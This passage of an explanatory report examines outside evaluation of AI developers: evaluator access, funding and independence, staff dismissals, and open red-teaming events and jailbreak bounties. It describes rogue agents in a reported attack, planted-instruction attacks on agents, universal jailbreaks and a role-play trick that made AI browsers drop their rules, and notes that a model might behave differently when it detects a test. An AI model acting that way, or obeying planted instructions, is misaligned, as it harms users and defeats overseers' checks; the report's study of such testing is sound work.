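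OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this is one of the seven principles the company published for assessors in September. Coordinated disclosure usually allows time for repairs but sets a deadline, and OpenAI's principle needs one too.

### When access does not produce evidence

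Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that companies' promised access leads to useful results. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the distinction in the title matters, because the investigators had plenty of material but no fully reliable way to turn it into findings. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the agents, far more than three people could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in API credits. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said this AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous".

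Who chooses the material also matters. Suppose a company has a million transcripts of its agents at work and an evaluator reads 1,000 without finding any misbehaviour. If the evaluator drew them at random, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 bad transcripts. If the company picked the 1,000, the evaluator can infer almost nothing about the rest, because they can't know what the company left out. An evaluator who can draw a small sample at random may learn more than one who is given a larger selection chosen by the company.

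Evaluators benefit from deciding beforehand what evidence would count against the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would refute. The claim that OpenAI's agents are "safe" would be much harder to refute, and an assessor could spend four months inside the company without settling it.

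This approach still depends on who writes the claims. A developer will prefer claims it expects to pass, and a report limited to those could look more reassuring than it should. Evaluators should be able to add their own claims and to publish any that the developer declined to have tested.

### Who is left out

Few organisations get deep access, and their interests overlap. All four of OpenAI's assessors are examining alignment, safeguards or the inner workings of models. None is assigned to check whether a hiring tool favours men or whether a chatbot misstates eviction deadlines. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators.

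A developer cannot host hundreds of research groups, because every visitor needs vetting, supervision and staff time. But most of the people left out do not need to work inside OpenAI. Bias and false advice appear in a product's answers, so a tester can measure them from outside.

Those testers need more than an ordinary account. On an account limited to 100 messages a day, the 3,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would take 30 days, and the developer may replace the model before the tester finishes. Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits can prevent testers from getting statistically meaningful results, and that other researchers can repeat a test only if the same version stays available after newer ones appear.

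Programmes for outside researchers have mostly reduced the price of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered approved applicants free API credit, which helps a student who could not otherwise afford 3,000 trials. But credit does not let researchers switch off a filter, see a system prompt or keep using an old model. A more useful programme would also raise usage limits, keep tested versions available for a guaranteed period, and provide word probabilities where the security risk is low. The developer could do all of this through its API, so researchers would not need a supervised visit.

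Researchers can download an open-weight model and study any part of it for as long as they like. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from such work. It is a good way to develop tests and learn how models fail in general, but it cannot establish how a particular closed product behaves. Outsiders who want to know that must rely on the developer or on one of the few evaluators it has given access.

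## Who pays, and whether evaluators can stay independent

Evaluators need money and access, and whoever provides either can influence their work without asking for a favourable report. For example, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose a different evaluator next time.

### What testing costs

To show that a chatbot misstates eviction deadlines less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without an error, and a lawyer has to check them. At two minutes per answer, the checking takes 100 hours and costs $10,000 if the lawyer charges $100 an hour. Investigating a developer's own agents can cost far more. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, used $400,000 of API credits.

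A few evaluators can afford work on that scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The largest sums come from a developer, Anthropic, and its contractor, Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, though some may go to hiring and training rather than evaluations.

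Government budgets vary widely. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google paid outside researchers nearly $12 million in bounties across all its products in 2024, far less than Britain's initial funding.

### Where the money comes from

| Source | Who chooses the questions | Who can stop the work | What goes unpaid |
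|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | The developer, by listing eligible flaws | The developer | Tests that find nothing, and flaws not on the list |
| Developer contracts | The developer, after negotiation | The developer | Work by critics, and subjects the developer would rather avoid |
| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator | Donors | Subjects that interest no large donor |
| Government budgets | Officials | Officials and legislators | Subjects out of political favour |
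| Levies on developers | The body that receives the money | Legislators | Anything outside that body's remit |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer | Harms that never lead to a claim |

Bounties suit testers who expect to find a flaw quickly. Somebody who runs 3,000 trials and finds the chatbot reliable has produced useful evidence but earns nothing. The lawyer testing the chatbot on eviction deadlines would probably earn nothing even if they found errors, since companies rarely accept reports of invented facts.

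Under a contract, the developer pays the evaluator regardless of the result, so the evaluator can work more slowly and carefully, but the developer can still decide not to renew the contract.

Donors have less reason to want a developer to look good, but they have interests of their own. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In March, the same donor had given it $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. General support lets the recipient choose its questions, while a project grant gives the donor more say. Even general support creates some dependence when it is too large to replace easily.

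Government money removes the commercial pressure but adds a political one, as when officials told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments.

A levy would make developers pay without letting them choose who gets the money. The main American regulator of national banks already funds its examiners in roughly this way, by charging the banks it supervises. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold for audits, and $50 million from one with a hundred times that revenue. Legislators would have to protect the money from the industry's lobbying.

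Insurers have an unusual reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require developers that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. But an insurer has little reason to investigate harm that nobody will claim for, such as a hiring tool favouring men when applicants never learn of it.

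### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends mainly on five things. The first is whether a developer owns or governs the evaluator. The second is payment, which includes free computing as well as money and matters most when the amount depends on the result. The third is who decides what a report contains. The fourth is future business, because an evaluator may fear losing other contracts or continued access. The fifth is personal ties, including friendships, previous jobs, and jobs that staff hope to get later.

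An evaluator can be largely independent in some of these respects but not in others, so it helps little to call one "independent" without saying in which respects.

### METR: no fees, but close contacts

METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction. It lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

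Refusing company money makes METR more dependent on donors. Its founder, Barnes, has explained that it must compete with AI companies for staff who understand the latest safety research. METR also accepts substantial free use of the companies' models. It could probably pay for more of its computing with its $71 million in new commitments, but donations can't buy access to unreleased models.

METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. According to NPR, it has also said that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Its links to Anthropic's investors and staff have led some critics to doubt that it is independent, among them David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture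 for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses the conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure lets readers take those conflicts into account, but it does not make a researcher more willing to criticise a friend's work.

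The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how an evaluator that takes no fee can still feel pressure. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they also admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting it. Their admission, for which they deserve credit, suggests that the prospect of losing access can soften a report much as the prospect of losing a fee can.

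METR has gained more editorial control over time. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

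Those terms appear to have improved quickly under negotiation. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

### Accenture: two kinds of business with Anthropic

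Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's embedded evaluation. It justifies this by citing the urgency of the work and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP.

Accenture also makes money from the product it will evaluate. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The two companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs products around Claude. If the evaluators found that Claude could not safely handle clients' confidential files, their report would hurt a business their employer is building. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this conflict.

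Editorial control makes an evaluator's conflict of interest more damaging. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. When an evaluator can publish freely, other experts can check the full report for signs of leniency. Under Anthropic's terms, readers would see only a version that the company had approved.

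This arrangement fits Anthropic's own criteria poorly. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that the company says evaluators of leading models must meet: expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic pays Accenture, so Accenture is not economically independent, and a new evaluator that needs approval to publish does not meet the last condition.

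Accenture has some points in its favour. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator with one big contract may not be. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the work, so the evaluators need not be the people selling Claude. The arrangement is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture could strengthen its case by publishing how much it earns from Claude and guaranteeing that those sales do not affect the evaluators' pay or promotion.

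### Why financial auditors can take their clients' money

Payment can bias an evaluator even without a bribe. Most reports involve small judgements, such as whether three failures in 200 trials count as a serious problem. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may give the developer the benefit of the doubt each time.

An experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some evidence of this. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement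 came from the payment rule alone.

Defenders of developer-funded evaluation can reply that listed companies pay their financial auditors, and investors still rely on the accounts. Experience in the United States supports this only in part. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and auditors of American listed companies now work under restrictions that have few equivalents for AI evaluators:

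| Rule for financial auditors | Position of AI evaluators in the United States |
|---|---|
| The law requires an audit, so a company cannot dismiss its auditor and do without one | Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028, but no law makes developers admit evaluators |
| Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor | Developers choose their own evaluators |
| An auditor may not run a joint business with a client or sell it many kinds of consulting | Accenture can evaluate Claude while building a business on it |
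| The lead auditor must leave the account after five years, and a member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client | Evaluators set their own rules on conflicts |
| A public oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them | Nobody has comparable powers over evaluators |
| Companies and auditors follow common accounting standards | AEF-1 is voluntary and mainly concerns evaluators' working conditions |

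Financial auditors still miss frauds, so copying all these rules would not guarantee honest reports. Some would also burden a young field. For example, if every evaluator had to wait a year before working for a developer, small nonprofits might struggle to hire. But a ban on joint businesses would be a small burden, because it would only stop a firm from evaluating a product it also helps to sell.

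Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between companies and auditors. They also propose standard terms to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor, and urge research into payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Until such rules exist, the comparison with financial auditing does little to justify the way Anthropic pays Accenture.

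### The September letter

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on 18 September 2026. The same day, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared with more than 100 signatures, a number that later passed 200. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and several people who work for evaluators. Those people would benefit from better terms, but they also know where the current ones fail. The letter sets five conditions:

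1. **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. This would prevent the most obvious conflicts, and it appears to rule out Accenture at Anthropic. It does not ban fixed fees from developers, so an evaluator could still worry about renewal.
2. **Several evaluators with different views.** Developers should bring in organisations with different expertise and encourage them to publish their disagreements. This would stop a company from relying on one sympathetic evaluator. It would not help much if the company picked four that shared the same blind spot.
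3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings. Redactions should be limited in time and purpose. A company could then no longer bury a report or secretly remove its most important passage.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. This would reduce the temptation to soften a conclusion. Quietly offering an evaluator less access the next time is a harder kind of retaliation to prove.
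5. **Access equal to that of senior employees.** Evaluators should see what the company's own risk staff see and speak to employees privately, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. This would prevent a company from showing them only the evidence that favours it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close, although it also excludes the design of the company's models.

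The conditions would do most good together, because even full editorial control is of little use if the company selects the evidence.

However, the letter has no protection for employees who talk to evaluators.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

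OpenAI suspected some of its researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. This could be a sign of concealment, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

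Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the company gave him this explanation only verbally and did not say what he had done wrong or when. METR declined to comment.

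Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had needed the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have good reasons for speaking to an evaluator and still share something the company is entitled to protect. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether that happened.

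Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers, its vague explanation could discourage other employees from helping evaluators. In an open letter, the researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

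Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead included METR among its four assessors in November.

Anthropic gives its staff a clearer rule. They may tell METR's team whatever they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. A similar rule might not have prevented the dispute at OpenAI, which reportedly concerned model designs, but staff would have known in advance that they could not discuss the subject.

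## What open testing events have produced

Thousands of people have tested AI developers' models at open events and recorded tens of thousands of failures. These events have shown much less about how often the systems fail in ordinary use.

### DEF CON 2023: eight companies, 50 minutes each

DEF CON is a hacking convention held in Las Vegas every August. In 2023, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and the nonprofit SeedAI let any attendee test chatbots from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to try as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The three highest scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

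AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser's retrospective, explains that companies lost interest in the event after ChatGPT came out, because people were already posting its failures online and the organisers seemed to be offering more of the same. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. A successful trial with students and support from the White House brought the companies back, but the negotiations added the conditions that participants would not know whose chatbot they were testing and that disclosure would wait six months. Six months is about twice as long as Google Project Zero gives vendors, and keeping failures such as bad arithmetic secret protected nobody.

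According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the 2,244 participants had 17,469 conversations with the chatbots. They submitted 6,384 that they thought had met a challenge, and graders accepted 2,702. That is an acceptance rate of 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. The table combines the number of conversations from the slides with acceptance rates from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024).

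| What participants tried to get from the chatbot | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| False information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some people are worth less than others | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

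Participants found it much easier to make chatbots produce errors than open prejudice. One well-known trick for getting past a chatbot's instructions failed all 580 times, but chatbots often accepted a false premise. When a participant asked about the economic impact of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot described the country's high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. This was probably the event's most useful finding, because people who aren't trying to attack a chatbot ask such questions every day.

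The results were hard to act on. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints part of the organisers' final report, which acknowledges that the data did not identify the company behind each answer. A buyer could not tell which chatbot to avoid. A ranking would also have been unfair, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Google and Cohere employees helped write the final report, although both companies had models in the test. The authors say they analysed the data independently.

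The organisers had promised the report for February 2024, but it came out in April, nearly eight months after the event. By then, Anthropic and Google had released newer models.

Grading took a lot of work. At a trial at Howard University in July 2023, about one grader for every five participants was enough to keep up, which would mean 31 graders for a full room of 156 people. AI Village's organiser lacked the cultural background to grade some of the trial submissions, and concluded that final grades needed more than one person. At DEF CON itself, the network failed for about half an hour on the first day. A hurried repair to the login system also put participants' passwords into security logs, which the organisers then had to clean.

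### DEF CON 2024: one model and its documentation

The next year's event had fewer participants and a much stricter standard of proof. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that 495 people spent two days testing OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Participants had to show that the system did not match its model card, a published description of what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately written a card whose claims the system could not meet.

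Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recalls a claim on the card that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer does not contradict that claim, so participants had to collect enough answers to show that the real refusal rate was lower.

Participants could run their tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that runs a set of prompts repeatedly and stores the answers in a standard format, but most used a simpler web page. The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not report only the model's failures. The judges looked at whether a report contradicted the model card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. They made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports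 that passed them.

Most early reports contained only one bad answer. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that this did not impress the judges because, if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester will find a failure after 100 guesses on average. The judges raised the reward to $500 for a flaw that required a change to the model card and introduced a $50 reward for a single valid prompt. Most of the $50 rewards then went to jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying that reward for them.

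McGregor and colleagues still recommend some recognition for small findings. They describe a security engineer who was at first frustrated that the judges would not accept single prompts, and they believe the engineer would not have persisted without the $50 payments. The engineer, Dustin Farley, tells the same story in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. One of Farley's reports used 20 prompts, each run 25 times, and the judges still wanted more data. Their request was reasonable because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so 500 answers to 20 prompts provide less information about a category of questions than 500 answers to 500 prompts.

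Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo would summarise laws that do not exist. The first version of the report had eight prompts, and the judges asked for 20. They then added a warning to OLMo's model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional. One of Farley's reports led them to record that, for one kind of altered prompt, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from about 90% to between 66% and 72%.

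In total, participants sent in 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Farley received $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid.

Changing a model card does not change the model, and a tenant who asks OLMo about an eviction will probably never see the card. The warning therefore mainly helps companies deciding whether to build a legal service on OLMo. Still, the event produced a public statement of how a named system fails and, in some cases, how often, which the 2023 event could not. It also revealed that the organisers had connected the filter to OLMo more permissively than they intended. Some of the reported failures therefore came from that connection and might not occur in another product using the same model and filter.

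On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This rule excluded many of the failures that a varied crowd is supposed to find. Singapore's government kept other languages in its own challenge two years later. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares attempts to extract a protected phrase from a chatbot. Testers needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while a simple question worked immediately in Khmer.

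### Twitter's bounty for bias

Public bounties for AI failures predate ChatGPT. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's automatic image cropping seemed to favour white faces. The company studied the cropping program, confirmed that it did not treat everyone equally, and in the summer of 2021 gave the public a week to find other biases in its code.

The winner of Twitter's bias bounty challenge altered faces to test the company's image-cropping program and found that it favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned ones, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Other entrants showed that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured English text over Arabic. Because entrants had the code, they could change one feature at a time and run the program again, which gave them much better evidence than a collection of bad crops would have.

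Twitter received more than 30 entries in its algorithmic bias bounty and divided $7,000 among five winners. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril calculates that the prize money was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. A member of Twitter's ethics team said the company would have needed a year to find the same biases. Kayser-Bril also objects that Twitter opened a fairly unimportant program, its image cropper, instead of the one that selects posts or matches users with advertisements. Twitter had already begun to show uncropped pictures in May, so the findings could do it little harm.

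The bounty nevertheless showed that a company can judge reports of bias from the public if it prepares a scoring scheme. Twitter's scheme gave different points to different kinds of harm, and the company said it would use the scheme in its own reviews. Few companies have done the same, and hardly any of those that Piao and colleagues surveyed would accept such reports.

### Competitions to attack AI agents

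In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran a month-long competition to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, an agent acting as a medical clerk had access to 100 patients' records and had to avoid showing one patient another's file. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Automated systems judged each attempt first, and human experts were available for appeals.

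Every model repeatedly failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in which they planted instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on others too, which suggests that the models had many flaws in common.

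Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and tested them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Evaluators can run the same attacks on future models. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it from later competitions so that developers could not prepare for known attacks.

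The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. The work is worth much more than that to Gray Swan. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company uses data from its competition platform to train an automated attacker and a filter for AI products, and it has raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million. One tester who entered more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year earned $10,000. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" Here it was probably both. Participants joined willingly and readers got a detailed paper, but the developers under test helped sponsor the competition, and one of Gray Swan's founders sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

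Gray Swan has since repeated the exercise several times. By November 2026 it was also offering a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer co-sponsoring the bounty. This change is important because the 2025 agents used simulated tools, and a real product may have safeguards that a simulation lacks.

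Agents now vary widely in how well they resist planted instructions. In Gray Swan's own tests with 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These figures cannot be compared with the 2025 results, which came from a harder test in which nearly 2,000 people invented new attacks.

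### Developers' safety bounties

Developers have mostly used safety bounties to look for one rare and serious failure, a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has published the most informative results, from two trials of filters meant to stop Claude helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that none succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But that version of the filter was not yet practical, because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

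Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did after that, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged only one of their methods to be universal.

This does not establish that the first version was stronger. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in another 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The questions and conditions also differed. During the public week, an automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in ordinary service it could have updated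 them and investigated suspicious users.

Anthropic decided which successes counted as universal, a distinction that may matter more to the company than to the public. The other three methods also got answers to every question, though at least one had to be changed along the way. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the number of people, the hours and all four successes, so that readers could judge for themselves. In May 2025 the company moved the participants in its existing private bounty to a new invite-only programme for Claude Opus 4.

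OpenAI has revealed much less. It announced biology bounties for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for GPT-5 that September, each with ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all five of its questions with one prompt. Anyone who did so later could receive only a smaller award, at the company's discretion. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward, it did not say whether anyone had won before.

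Because participants sign non-disclosure agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody has succeeded, hardly anyone has tried, or several people have been paid. OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded without helping an attacker. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Redteaming Challenge Reveals* similarly calls on companies to explain what they do with red-team findings. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's public safety bounty, which covers agents and other products, pays up to $7,500, less than a sixth of the top biology reward.

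### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Attackers in the 2025 agent competition succeeded in 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of sessions, and they eventually produced 100% of the behaviours the organisers had targeted. All three rates come from the same data, and none is the probability that a customer's agent will leak a file on a given day.

That chance also depends on how often the agent meets an attack. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and planted instructions succeed 27% of the time. About 27 attacks a day will succeed if one task in 10,000 involves such instructions, and about 2,700 if one in 100 does. The competition could not measure how common attacks are in ordinary use because every participant was an attacker.

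At DEF CON 2023, graders accepted 76% of submissions for bad mathematics, but this rate depends on how well participants recognised failures as well as on how often the chatbots made them. Somebody who asked 50 sums and got one wrong answer would submit only the wrong one, and graders would record one success from one submission. Participants produced accepted failures in about 15% of all conversations, but that figure still depends on how hard they tried.

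People at these events also choose what to look for. At DEF CON 2023, participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number in 2,350 conversations and to elicit false information about citizens' rights in only 275. In 2024, McGregor and colleagues found that most submissions tried to get around safeguards, which hackers enjoy doing. Tenants or nurses would have tested other things. A short list of failures on a subject may mean only that few participants were interested in it.

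The usual confidence intervals for failure rates do not suit open testing events, because they require independent trials of the same thing. Participants learn from their failures, reuse prompts that work and direct their effort towards the prizes. In the agent competition, OpenAI's o3 model was added after testers had been practising for weeks, and the organisers warned that this might have made it look weaker than it was.

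Comparisons between models are fairer when every model faces the same attacks. In 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, counting an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Grok and Gemini had weaker safeguards, but the other two models may still be breakable, because FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and someone at an open event might invent a new one.

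Results also get out of date, since a developer may change the model, the filter or the instructions a week after an event.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. For example, it might detect that a clinic with 100 invented patients is simulated. It could then be more careful than usual, which would hide failures, or treat the test as a game and break rules it would follow in a real clinic. Testing the actual product with the testers' own accounts reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a strange request can look like a test there too.

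### When one failure is enough

Anthropic's week of public testing showed that its filters did not stop every universal jailbreak. A single failure is enough to establish this, even if the participants were unusually skilled. Nor does it matter that they chose to take part, since people who want help with a chemical weapon are also self-selected.

A single case can also justify action when the harm would be severe or the fix is obvious. If someone can get a clinic's agent to show one patient another's records, the clinic should restrict the agent's access without waiting to learn how often this happens.

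Challenging a claim about a rate takes more than one failure. Suppose a tester writes 20 new toxic questions about a minority group, and a model that supposedly refuses 95% of such questions answers four. If the claim were true, four or more answers would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so the tester would have a decent case against it. But the calculation is valid only if the tester wrote the questions before seeing the answers. A tester who tried 200 questions and kept the 20 that produced the worst results would have shown almost nothing about the rate.

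Shea-Blymyer asks whether a 90% refusal rate for questions about left-handed people should lead to a change in the model card. The answer depends partly on how the tester chose that group. If a tester checks 20 groups, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one group will look worse by chance. The tester should repeat the check on that group with new questions before reporting the result.

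Open events are best at finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure. Someone then has to measure those failures properly. The 2024 judges required Shea-Blymyer to do this for false legal advice. To learn how often customers get such advice, an evaluator would need a random sample of real conversations, which only the developer can supply.

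## Where a report goes: forms, recipients and coordination

A flaw in one company's AI system often exists in its competitors' systems too. In the summer of 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a way to make several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, abandon their safety rules. The attack led the model behind the browser to respond as if it were playing a game. Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that, according to LayerX, the companies have fixed the problem.

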